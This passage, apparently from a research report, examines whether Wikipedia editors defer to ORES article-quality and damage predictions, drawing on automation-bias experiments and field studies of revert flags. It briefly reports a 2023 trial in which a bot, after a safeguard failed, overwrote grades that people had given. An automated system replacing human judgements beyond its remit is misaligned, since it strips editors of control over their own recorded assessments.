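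The codes addressed a problem that remains in Rater. When an assessor accepts a prefilled B without reading the article, the page history shows a person's name beside the grade. A bot's C marked "unreviewed" would have been cruder, but readers would have known more about where it came from. Researchers could have excluded such grades from their data, and editors could have looked for them when deciding what to check. Still, "approved" would have meant only that somebody had confirmed the grade. An editor clearing a long list of unreviewed grades could have approved them as casually as an assessor can save a form in Rater.

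AutoAssessBot appears never to have run. This is consistent with the 2024 text of the guideline, which describes bots that work from existing tags and editors' choices rather than from predictions.

A safeguard failed in a 2023 trial of a later bot, AussieBot, and six of the bot's 52 edits replaced a grade that a person had given. That is about 12 per cent, though the trial was so small that the true rate could plausibly be between 5 and 23 per cent. The trial led to a repair, but it is unclear how many grades, if any, the bot wrote afterwards.

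The six edits show that the bot sometimes automatically replaced people's grades with its own. To restore an old grade, somebody had to notice the change, look through the page history and edit the talk page. The edits are not evidence about the accuracy of the article-quality model, since a replacement grade could have been better than the original.

WikiProject Military history has its own bot, MilHistBot, but it isn't clear how much the bot's grades depend on ORES. A project bot can combine a prediction with fixed rules, such as a check for footnotes, so its grade may differ from the predicted class even though the prediction helped determine the grade.

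### Whether editors use predictions more than before

Since 2015, article-quality predictions have spread from an experimental service to the New Pages Feed, Rater and student coursework. It is unclear whether editors have also come to rely on them more, because there appear to be no published counts over time of Rater's users, the grades they save with it, or the predicted grades that bots have written.

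The shrinking backlog of ungraded articles doesn't show how many were graded with Rater. Assessors could have graded most of them with or without it, and bots could have copied grades from elsewhere on the talk page.

Traffic on Wikimedia's servers would be a poor measure of how often editors read predictions. The New Pages Feed fetches scores for a whole list of articles at once, so it can retrieve hundreds of predictions for a patroller who reads none of them. Counts of bot edits would also be misleading, because a bot that moves an existing class from one banner to another sets a class without reassessing the article. The 2023 reform also complicates comparisons across years, because one shared grade can now replace several separate ones.

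Rater's saved preferences are a better starting point. Rater stores each editor's preferences on a user subpage called raterPrefs.json, and the page's history should show when the editor turned the ORES option on or off. These histories wouldn't include people who installed Rater and never changed a setting, and they wouldn't show how many articles each editor graded. Still, they could show whether prefilling has become more common among editors who do change their settings.

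Even a steep rise in use wouldn't establish that editors defer more. Take two invented years in which assessors save the same number of grades:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Grades saved | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Assessor saw a prediction | 200 | 800 |
| Assessor's own reading would have given another class | 80 | 320 |
| Assessor recorded the predicted class anyway | 40 | 80 |
| Rate of deference when the two conflict | 50% | 25% |

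Four times as many assessors see a prediction in the later year, and the number of deferred grades doubles from 40 to 80. But the share of assessors who defer when they disagree with the model falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The word "increasingly" could refer to the number of deferrals, which matters most to someone worried about the grades on talk pages, or to the rate of deferral, which matters to someone asking whether editors have become more submissive.

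The mix of people using the tool can change too. If Rater's first users were experienced assessors and later ones were newcomers, the average rate of deference could rise even if no individual became more deferential. Recorded classes would also match predicted ones more often if the model improved, because careful readers would agree with it more often. Usage counts can show how many editors had the opportunity to defer, but not how many did.

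## Why people accept automated judgements without checking them

No one seems to have run a controlled experiment on assessors who see article-quality predictions. The best evidence on why people accept a computer's answer comes from studies of simulated flying, medical imaging, forecasting and text labelling, none of which involve either of Wikipedia's models. Researchers have found several distinct causes, as well as conditions in which people trust a good algorithm too little.

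### Less attention for a system that usually works

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier studies and explained complacency in terms of attention. It occurs when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one. If the automated system has rarely failed, watching it closely seems to bring little benefit and takes time from other work. The person therefore watches it less, which causes harm only when the system fails.

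*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment from the late 1990s in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target. They also had to press a button when they passed a marker on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

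The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. Both groups had the gauges and the map on screen, so the aid evidently made students watch them less.

This doesn't show that workload caused the lapses, because both groups had the same tasks. Under the attention account, students who watched the gauges less should have had better joystick control, but Skitka found no significant difference.

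The students did not overestimate the aid either. The experimenters had warned them that it could fail, and on average they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. People can evidently stop checking a system even when they consider it mediocre.

### Acting on a wrong instruction

The aid in the flight experiment also gave six wrong instructions, such as to respond to a gauge that was in its normal range. The students knew that the gauges and map were always accurate, so a glance at them would have shown that an instruction was wrong. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six.

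Some students may not have looked at the gauge (unexamined acceptance), while others may have looked and believed the aid anyway (deference). Both groups would have pressed the same button.

Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with 84 for students without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the twelve where it was wrong. At those rates, an aid would have to be right more than about 80 per cent of the time to increase the number of correct responses, though people might follow a worse aid less often.

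A more recent experiment found much less of this behaviour. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. When the task was easy and an AI system gave the wrong answer, the public followed it about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent. Participants' scores in practice rounds did not predict who would follow the wrong answer.

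### Starting from the model's number

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to estimate closer to that number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. It can affect even people who examine a case carefully, because they may start from the suggested answer and adjust it too little.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time seeing an AI system's estimate. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In their new estimates, the experts gave the system's number almost as much weight as their own earlier one. They gave it more weight when they had to work quickly.

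The AI system improved the experts' accuracy overall. But in about 7 per cent of the assisted judgements, an expert whose original answer was on the correct side of a clinical threshold switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. That percentage is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Some of the AI's apparent influence may be ordinary inconsistency, because experts who judge the same image twice change some answers anyway, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI.

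Experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Rosbach and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and others in which people predicted students' performance with help from an AI system, a task closer to grading articles. Participants found it harder to move away from the system's prediction if they were short of time, and easier if they knew more about the subject.

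### A suggestion already in the form

A prefilled class like Rater's is easy to accept, and people may also take it as a recommendation. An experiment has to separate the effect of prefilling from the effect of seeing a suggestion at all.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, came close to doing this. They recruited 410 people online to label quotations from community discussions, using categories that left a lot of room for interpretation. In the main experiment, the quotations were about health and vaccination in New York, and five people labelled each one. Some participants worked unaided. Others saw a list of labels suggested by GPT-4, an older language model, with or without a note that the list came from AI. Another group saw the suggested labels highlighted in the form.

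Without help, a majority of the five readers chose only 40 per cent of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. Among people who saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the suggestions appeared. The share of suggested labels chosen by all five readers rose from 8 per cent to between 28 and 38 per cent, and was highest when the suggestions were highlighted. Most of the change thus came from showing a suggestion, and highlighting added ten percentage points at most. The extra effect of highlighting is less certain, because the reported significance test compares highlighting with no suggestions.

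The participants don't seem to have rushed. They spent an average of 54 seconds on each quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. All groups failed simple comprehension checks about equally often, and those with suggestions felt more confident in their answers. This looks more like deferring to GPT-4 than accepting its suggestions without examining them.

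However, the form had 20 labels, and a suggestion could have reminded readers of a suitable one they had overlooked. An assessor who hesitates between C and B is already considering both, so a suggestion could have a smaller effect on grades.

### Leaving the responsibility to something else

People often make less effort when they share responsibility for a task, and they may treat a machine as someone to share it with. After the flights, Skitka asked students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility". Those who agreed more strongly made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for following wrong instructions (1 would be a perfect correlation). But the students answered after the task, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

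Having a second person who could check the gauges did not guarantee that anyone would. In another experiment, 144 students flew the same kind of simulation, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. Pairs missed about as many events as individuals and followed about as many wrong instructions. However, the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so a pair had less than twice as much attention to give the simulation as one person.

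### When people turn against an algorithm

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people can be too reluctant to follow a computer. In the first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and tried to predict how well real students had done. A statistical model did the same task with the same information.

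Before the main task, participants made 15 forecasts themselves, saw the model's forecasts, or did both, and learned the student's actual result after each one. A control group did neither. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for the next ten students. Those who had seen the model's results had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Four more studies, each with 206 to 1,036 participants, produced the same pattern. People lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

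In *Algorithm Aversion*, participants became averse to the model after seeing it make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human forecaster. *Algorithm Aversion* is nevertheless often cited as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

In one experiment, Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their estimate. On average, participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45 per cent of the way towards it, while those who believed it came from people moved 30 per cent.

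When people estimated the weight of a person in a photograph, even those who thought the advice came from an algorithm adjusted their estimates too little. The person weighed 164 pounds, and following the advice more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. In a later experiment, professionals who made forecasts in their work relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Resisting a model's advice therefore does not necessarily show good judgement.

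The two sets of findings can both be true because the participants faced different decisions. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes and had to use it for all ten forecasts or none, whereas Logg's had seen no mistakes and could move their estimates as far towards the advice as they liked. The difference matters for Rater, which lets an editor accept one prediction and change the next. In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) reported that people are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

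### What newer experiments change

Much of the older research concerned busy operators who had to watch several instruments. Recent studies have found over-reliance among people with one task and no time pressure, and suggest that it depends heavily on how hard the answer is to check. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas emissions figure, supposedly extracted by AI, and participants had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted different kinds of errors.

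| Study | People and task | Share of wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students, wrong instructions in a simulated flight | 65% |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | General public, easy identification | 18% |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | West Point cadets, easy identification | 8% |
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers, misspelled figures | 18% |
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers, figures from the wrong year or category | About 23% |
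| Beck and colleagues | Online workers, figures that broke a rule in the instructions | 69% |

Participants usually noticed a mistyped number, since they could compare it with the table. They missed most errors that required them to understand and apply a rule, although the rules were on every screen. But the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. Some participants may have accepted a wrong figure because they didn't understand the rule, and would have got it wrong on their own.

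Half of the participants had to supply the right value whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. This is what one would expect if people avoid extra work. The effect was small and did not reduce accuracy, because these participants also left more of the correct figures alone.

Two results don't fit earlier findings. In some versions of the task, the first three suggestions were all wrong, but participants were no more suspicious of the next seven. Dietvorst's participants learned the correct answer after every forecast, whereas these participants had to spot the errors themselves. A run of mistakes may cause little aversion if nobody points them out. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no clear difference, perhaps because it was too small or people were already doing their best.

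Participants who liked AI and automation accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did. But fewer than half of the participants had answered the questions about their attitudes, and in the West Point comparison, beliefs about AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

The choice of participants could explain part of the over-reliance in such experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all gave experts a task that suited their work, while many of the others used paid online workers who had no stake in the result. The pathologists show that experts can still be swayed, but not that they accept wrong answers as often as online workers do.

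Checking text also takes more effort than reading a gauge. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of data labelling, found that people who saw a language model's explanations agreed more with its labels. It attributes such acceptance partly to the mental effort of reading and verifying text, which people may not think worthwhile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A rate from any one of these experiments therefore can't be assumed to apply to assessors.

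### What this suggests about assessors

The experiments involved other people and other tasks, so applying these findings to assessors is inference. Complacency is the most puzzling case, because the article-quality model is so often wrong in the middle of the scale that assessors would seem to have little reason to trust it. They may not notice these errors because they get little feedback. Someone who records a B for the lighthouse article sees no correct answer afterwards and may never hear about the grade again.

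Accurate predictions on easy articles could also make assessors trust the model too much on harder ones. The model recognises most stubs, and many ungraded articles are probably short. An assessor might see a long run of sensible labels before reaching the lighthouse article and check it no more closely than the stubs. The backlog also competes for attention, because time spent on the lighthouse article can't be spent on other ungraded articles. However, an assessor has no manual task to perform at the same time and can stop whenever they like, so the pressure is milder than in the flight simulation and mostly self-imposed.

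The model's most important mistakes are hard to see. An assessor would easily reject a "Featured Article" label on three thin paragraphs, but to reject the B rating, they have to notice the gap in the lighthouse's history and decide that it matters. This is more like applying the emissions rules than spotting a mistyped number.

Anchoring should have the most effect when the criteria leave room for doubt. In the weighted sum, Start counts as 1, C as 2 and B as 3. An assessor whose own reading puts the lighthouse article at 2.4 would rate it C. If the model predicts B and the assessor moves 45 per cent of the way towards that prediction, as Logg's participants did on average, the score rises to 2.67, which rounds to B.

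An assessor who would have given the article a Start would move from 1 to 1.9 and record a C. The prediction would have changed the grade, but this isn't deference as defined here, because the recorded class would match neither the prediction nor the assessor's own reading. Real assessors don't calculate like this, and nobody knows how much weight they give the model.

Prefilling the field could strengthen the effect, though the labelling experiment suggests that even a prediction shown beside an empty field could have considerable influence. Wikipedia also makes it easy for assessors to share responsibility. They can suppose that the model has seen far more articles than they have, or that another editor will correct a bad grade. If everyone who watches the page thinks the same, nobody checks the grade. A wrong grade on one article also does little visible harm, so careful reading seems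 less worthwhile.

Several things make assessors less likely to defer. Many know their subject, and people with relevant experience relied less on AI in the pathology study. A maritime historian is more likely to notice the missing keepers than someone working through the backlog. Assessors are also volunteers who chose this work, and some take pride in their judgement. This pride could protect them from bad predictions, but it could also make them ignore good ones, as the professionals in Logg's study did.

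The public edit history makes assessors accountable, at least in principle, because anyone can ask the person who recorded a grade to explain it. This probably discourages absurd grades more than unchecked ones, which can look reasonable.

Editors who see the model make mistakes could come to distrust it, as participants did in Dietvorst's studies. An assessor who sees it call a C-class article "Featured" may start to doubt its other labels, including some that are right. Less obvious mistakes can only have this effect on people who read closely enough to find them. Careful assessors may therefore grow more sceptical with experience while those who skim grow more trusting, even if both see the same predictions.

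## What happened when Wikipedia showed editors automated damage flags

The best field evidence on how Wikipedia's editors respond to predictions concerns the damage model, not the article-quality model. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) studied 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. They found that editors undid edits far more often when the scores were just high enough for the software to flag them as possibly damaging than when the scores fell just short. A later study of 17 editions found much smaller effects. Neither study shows for certain whether the flags changed editors' judgement or only which edits they looked at.

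### Coloured flags and arbitrary cutoffs

Wikipedia's Recent Changes page lists the latest edits to the whole site, and an editor's watchlist lists the latest edits to pages the editor follows. On both lists, an add-on called RCFilters puts a coloured dot beside an edit if its ORES damage score is high enough. The score estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the edit is damaging.

A yellow flag means "maybe damaging", orange means "likely damaging" and red means "very likely damaging". The yellow cutoff is low, so it catches most of the damage but also many harmless edits, while the higher red cutoff misses more damage but is usually right. Patrollers can choose which colours they see, and yellow is off by default. The researchers left out green flags, which mark edits that are probably good.

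Engineers set different cutoffs for different language editions and adjusted them as the models changed and editors gave feedback. Suppose the yellow cutoff on one edition is 0.30. An edit that scores 0.299 gets no flag and one that scores 0.301 gets a yellow flag, although their predicted chances of being damaging are almost the same. If editors undo far more of the edits just above the cutoff than just below it, the flag is the obvious explanation.

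This is the idea behind regression discontinuity, a method that estimates the effect of a cutoff by comparing cases just above it with cases just below it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used only edits whose scores lay within 0.03 of a cutoff, so in the example they would compare edits from 0.27 to 0.30 with edits from 0.30 to 0.33. Even in that narrow window, editors undo more of the higher-scoring edits with or without a flag. The researchers therefore estimated the trend on each side and measured the gap between the two trends at the cutoff itself:

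log [ P(reverted) / P(not reverted) ] = a + b × d + τ × F + g × d × F

Here d is the edit's score minus the cutoff, and F is 1 for a flagged edit and 0 for an unflagged one. The baseline a differs between language editions, b is the slope below the cutoff, and g is the change in slope above it. Since d is zero at the cutoff, τ is the entire difference in the model between flagged and unflagged edits at that point.

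The method assumes that editors have little control over which side of the cutoff their edits land on, and that nothing else changes at the same score. A vandal could in theory adjust an edit to stay just under the yellow cutoff, but this would be a lot of work, and somebody would probably undo the edit anyway.

An edit counted as reverted if another person restored the page to its earlier state within 48 hours. The researchers had records of about 14.2 million edits near the yellow cutoffs, 2.3 million near the orange and 395,000 near the red, and drew a weighted sample from them. They used the scores and cutoffs in force at the time of each edit.

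### How much difference a flag made

The percentages below are the model's estimates for English Wikipedia, with 95 per cent credible intervals (ranges that, given the model, have a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value). The effects used to calculate them were estimated from all the editions together.

| Flag | Reverted just below the cutoff | Reverted just above it | Approximate rise |
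|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, "maybe damaging" | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% | 12 points |
| Orange, "likely damaging" | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% | 22 points |
| Red, "very likely damaging" | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% | 7 points |

At the yellow cutoff, τ is 1.23, so a flag multiplies the odds of a revert by about 3.4. Editors reverted about 17 of every 100 edits just above this cutoff, and they would have reverted only five or six without the flag. So patrollers did not treat a yellow flag as an instruction to revert, though some of the other 83 edits may have survived because nobody looked at them.

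These are averages over everyone who might have reverted an edit, including people who never saw a flag. The effect on those who saw flags was presumably larger, particularly for yellow flags, which patrollers had to switch on.

The red result is the least secure. On some language editions, bots automatically revert edits that score above the "very likely damaging" cutoff, so they may account for part of the seven-point rise. Huggle, another anti-vandalism tool, also uses ORES scores, but it combines them with other information and sorts edits by how suspicious they are, so there is no reason to expect it to cause a sudden jump at an RCFilters cutoff.

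Halfaker was evaluating a system he had helped build. The team has published its data and code, so other researchers can check the analysis.

### Registered and unregistered editors

Besides the flag, patrollers can see signs of who made an edit. An edit by someone without an account appeared under an IP address instead of a username, and a red username shows that an editor has no user page, which usually means a newcomer. Patrollers have long watched both groups closely. TeBlunthuis and colleagues wanted to know whether flags would reduce or worsen this unequal treatment.

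| Cutoff and editor | Reverted without a flag | Reverted with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow, registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange, unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange, registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Near the orange cutoff, patrollers reverted unflagged edits by unregistered editors more than twice as often as those by registered editors. Flags made the two rates much closer, mainly by increasing reverts of registered editors' work, even though the damage model was biased against unregistered editors. At the red cutoff, the flags' effect was slightly larger for unregistered editors.

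The rise for all editors at the yellow cutoff, about 12 points, is larger than the rise for either group in this table. It should fall between the two unless the mix of editors changes abruptly at the cutoff. The researchers fitted a separate model for each comparison, so the narrow intervals probably understate the uncertainty in the percentages.

By contrast, flags at the yellow cutoff widened the gap in revert rates between registered editors with and without a user page. A flag raised the rate from 5.6 to 18.1 per cent for editors without a user page, but only from 4.0 to 7.4 per cent for those with one. The researchers found no clear difference at the other two cutoffs.

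### Did the flags direct attention or replace judgement?

One possible explanation is that flags help patrollers find edits to check. There are far too many edits for volunteers to read them all, so they miss most harmful edits just below the cutoff. Patrollers read the flagged edits and decide for themselves whether to revert them. Flags would then raise the revert rate without patrollers deferring to the model.

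On the other interpretation, the flag itself influences which edits patrollers revert. A patroller who can't tell whether an edit is clumsy or malicious reverts it because of the orange dot, when they would otherwise have let it stand. Or they see the dot and revert the edit without reading it properly.

The researchers favour an explanation based on attention. Hill writes in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2026), on the blog copyrighteous, that patrollers already watch unregistered editors, so a flag adds little there, but that it exposes damage by registered editors that patrollers would otherwise have missed. This explanation fits the registration results well but the user-page results badly. Patrollers also treat a missing user page as a warning sign, yet flags had a larger effect on editors without one. The researchers suggest that these editors may not attract much extra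 scrutiny after all, or that a flag can replace some warning signs and reinforce others.

An orange dot and a red username together may convince a patroller when neither would alone. That would be a change in judgement, or at least in how much evidence the patroller requires.

In the most useful test, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often someone other than the original author or the reverting editor undid a revert. If flags led patrollers to revert good edits without thinking, this should have happened more often. For unregistered editors' edits, the share of reverts undone instead fell slightly, from 3.08 to 2.81 per cent at the orange cutoff and from 3.33 to 2.92 per cent at the red, with no clear change at the yellow. For registered editors without user pages, there was no clear change at any cutoff.

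The orange figures can be combined with the revert rates for a rough estimate. Take 1,000 edits by unregistered editors at that cutoff.

| | Without a flag | With a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Edits reverted | 335 | 502 |
| Reverts a third editor undid | 10 | 14 |
| Share of reverts undone | 3.08% | 2.81% |

The flag leads to 167 more reverts, and third editors undo about four more reverts as a result. That is about 2 per cent of the additional reverts, slightly lower than the share undone among reverts that would have happened anyway. Careless reverts would probably be undone more often, which suggests that patrollers were not reverting flagged edits indiscriminately.

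The fall in disputed reverts is weaker evidence against deference than it looks. A third editor who checks the revert may see the same orange dot beside the original edit and decide that the revert must have been right. Two people would then have deferred to the model, and the revert would go undisputed. The fall is only three or four tenths of a percentage point, small enough for this to explain all of it.

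Most reverts also get little scrutiny. A third editor has to come across the revert, disagree with it and undo it. The original author has the best reason to object, but this measure leaves out the author's objections. A newcomer whose edit is reverted may also leave rather than object. Some undone reverts, though, are probably part of a content dispute and don't mean that the first revert was a mistake.

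A good outcome doesn't rule out deference either. TeBlunthuis and colleagues had considered two theories before they looked at the data. The first was that people who decide quickly rely on conspicuous signals, so patrollers might act on the model's false alarms, and third editors would undo more of their reverts. The second was that a score based on the community's own standards might make decisions depend less on each patroller's whims, and third editors would undo fewer. Third editors did undo fewer, which fits the second theory. But patrollers who replace their own judgement with a shared standard are still deferring, even if most people like the result.

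Attention probably explains much of the rise at the yellow and orange cutoffs, because patrollers have far more edits than they can read and they left most yellow-flagged edits in place. The study can't show how much of the rise is due to deference. That would require comparing patrollers' judgments of the same edit with and without its flag. A flag also doesn't have to lead to a revert. In 2015, MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence Aims to Make Wikipedia Friendlier and Better* reported that a tool using ORES could advise a patroller to be careful and write to the person whose edit they were about to undo.

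### A second study with much smaller effects

In *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, Wang and Zhu (2022) applied the same kind of equation and the same 0.03 window to about four million edits from 2019 and 2020. They excluded editions that lacked one of the three flags, which left 17 editions. Their results clearly conflict with the earlier ones.

| Flag | τ, TeBlunthuis and colleagues | Odds of a revert multiplied by | τ, Wang and Zhu | Odds of a revert multiplied by |
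|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1.23 | 3.4 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Orange | about 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| Red | 0.41 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 1.2 |

(The orange value for the earlier study is a calculation from its percentages.)

Wang and Zhu find that the red flag raises the chance of a revert by about three percentage points and that the other two flags have hardly any effect overall. Hill's blog post describes their work as replicating much of the original. That is fair for the direction of the overall effect, but a flag that triples the odds of a revert would lead to very different conclusions about editors than one that raises them by 2 per cent.

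The cutoffs may be part of the reason. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reconstructed which cutoff applied when each edit was made. Wang and Zhu describe cutoffs that vary between editions and flags, but don't mention changes over time. If they used the wrong cutoff for some edits, there would be flagged and unflagged edits on both sides of it, and the jump would shrink. They also don't mention a 48-hour limit on reverts. Without that limit, a flag that only made patrollers act sooner would have less effect on the count. These explanations are guesses, and nobody seems to have reconciled the two analyses.

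Wang and Zhu checked one assumption of the method more directly than the earlier team. They looked for sudden changes at the cutoffs in features such as page length and number of external links, and found none. This makes it less likely that edits on either side of the cutoffs already differed.

Wang and Zhu were mainly interested in how communities differ. In small editions, with fewer than 100,000 new edits a month, the yellow flag had a large effect (τ = 1.26), but patrollers there revert so few edits near that cutoff that the share reverted rose by only 2.4 percentage points. In medium and large editions the yellow flag had almost no effect. The red flag raised the share reverted by about 3.6 points in large editions and had no detectable effect in small ones. Wang and Zhu suggest that busy patrollers use the system to remove the worst vandalism quickly, while patrollers in small communities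 have time to check anything doubtful.

The researchers also sorted edits by how many people had edited the same article in roughly the two weeks before and after. On the least active articles, a yellow flag raised the revert rate by about half a percentage point, but on busier ones they detected no effect. This is what we would expect if flags work by drawing editors' attention, because people who already follow an article don't need a flag to notice a bad edit. But those people may also know the subject better and trust their own judgement more, so the result doesn't rule out deference.

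Neither study shows whether editors came to rely on the flags more over time. Wang and Zhu didn't examine changes within their study period, and they note that patrollers may use the system differently as they get used to it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare moderation before and after ORES was introduced, but revert rates fluctuated too much for them to isolate its effect.

### When the anti-vandalism bot stopped working

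Bot outages are another way to find out how much people depend on automation. ClueBot NG, which reverts vandalism on English Wikipedia without human approval, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for between several days and several weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared these periods with normal operation. The time taken to revert an edit almost doubled during the outages. Fewer of the edits made in those periods were reverted quickly, but people and other tools eventually reverted the damaging ones.

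ClueBot NG made most of its reverts within a minute of the edit, according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), and no other tool could do the same early work. Wikipedia relied on the bot for speed, so vandalism stayed visible to readers for longer without it. But patrollers could evidently still recognise vandalism and still cared about it, even though a bot normally dealt with it.

The bot had been making these decisions by itself, so its outages are weak evidence of how people decide when they see a prediction. The outages were also too short to show what happens to editors who learn the work with an automated system and never do it any other way.

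### The newer damage models

Wikimedia now recommends the Revert Risk models, which predict whether editors will revert an edit, over the ORES damage model. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023), which introduced the multilingual Revert Risk model, reports that ORES covered too few languages, was not precise enough, and was biased against anonymous users. The new model outperformed ORES.

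A better model gives patrollers better advice, but that doesn't show whether they check it. No published study seems to have measured how Revert Risk flags affect editors' decisions. Wikimedia's engineers plan to measure editors' activity. According to a project description on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker, they expect editors with a new moderator dashboard to patrol more edits once the flags reach more Wikipedias. An increase could mean that patrollers are finding more damage or spending less time on each edit.

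The new flags will depend on cutoffs too. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters* proposes starting with a single cutoff of 0.95. A later analysis of about 3.4 million edits to German Wikipedia, also on Wikimedia Phabricator, arrived at 0.56 by accepting that the model would flag 15 per cent of the edits that editors did not revert.

Most edits are harmless, so a rate that low can still produce mostly false flags. Suppose editors would revert 50 edits out of 1,000. At this cutoff the model would wrongly flag about 143 of the other 950. Even if it also caught all 50 bad edits, roughly three-quarters of the flagged edits would be ones that editors wouldn't revert. Patrollers who accepted the flags without reading the edits would do a lot of harm.

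Wikimedia has also taken the patroller out of some decisions with Automoderator, which reverts edits by itself when their Revert Risk score passes a cutoff. On Turkish Wikipedia, with a very cautious cutoff of 0.99, it handled less than 1 per cent of reverts, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. The team considered lower cutoffs and wanted to know how often editors had reversed human reverts at each level of risk, which is close to the measure TeBlunthuis and colleagues used. For the multilingual model, the team estimates on Wikimedia Phabricator that a cutoff of 0.87 would give an error rate of about 1 per cent, and 0.65 about 10 per cent. If software removes more of the obvious vandalism, patrollers will be left with the doubtful edits, where their judgement is most useful.

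### What carries over to article grades

The way patrollers reacted to the damage flags is good evidence that Wikipedia volunteers respond to predictions in the tools they use every day. Unlike most participants in the laboratory studies, these patrollers were not being paid or tested. They were also free to ignore every flag. Assessors probably take at least some notice of a predicted class too.

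The New Pages Feed also uses cutoffs to turn scores into grades, so a trivial difference in score could give the lighthouse article a B instead of a C. Researchers could in principle compare articles on either side of a cutoff.

The size of the effect does not carry over to article grades. Flags influence which of thousands of edits a patroller opens, and this may account for much of their effect. An assessor using Rater has usually chosen an article before seeing its predicted grade. If the prediction then changes the assessor's grade, it might have drawn attention to something in the article, such as its footnotes, but it is more likely to have influenced or replaced the assessor's judgement. An effect of the same size would therefore be more worrying for grades than for reverts.

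Quality predictions are more similar to damage flags when they help editors choose which articles to check. When a WikiProject rechecks articles whose recorded and predicted classes differ, it uses the article-quality model much as patrollers use flags, and its members can still read each article and decide for themselves.

Patrollers who aren't sure about an edit can leave it for someone else, and they may have done so with many of the yellow-flagged edits. An assessor can also leave the lighthouse article ungraded when unsure whether it is a B or a C, but a prefilled B may make that less likely.

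How often reverts are undone is a poor guide to how often anyone would catch a mistaken grade. Someone whose work is wrongly reverted may notice and complain, but a wrong grade removes nothing from the article. An editor who rereads the article years later and sees that the grade doesn't fit may assume the text has changed since it was graded.

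## How editors question, correct and overrule the models

Editors have persuaded ORES's developers to change models they disagreed with, and on Spanish Wikipedia they shut down a bot that acted too readily on the scores. So at least some volunteers check predictions before believing them. It is harder to tell whether an assessor does the same when the lighthouse article's grading form opens with B already filled in. Few people made these corrections, and some of the best-documented cases concern the damage model rather than the article-quality model.

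### What editors told interviewers

For *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020), Smith, Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people by phone or video about ORES and what they wanted from it. Seven were editors, two were volunteer software developers and two were outside researchers. The other five had helped to build ORES or worked for the Wikimedia Foundation. One of these five, Halfaker, also co-wrote the study, and so took no part in the analysis or in writing the results.

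The editors described using predictions to find work. One who reviews new pages said they gave "a heads-up" about things that might need attention. Another used the coloured flags on Recent Changes to find edits worth looking at. Editors also preferred a model that flags too much to one that misses problems, which makes sense only if somebody reads whatever the model flags.

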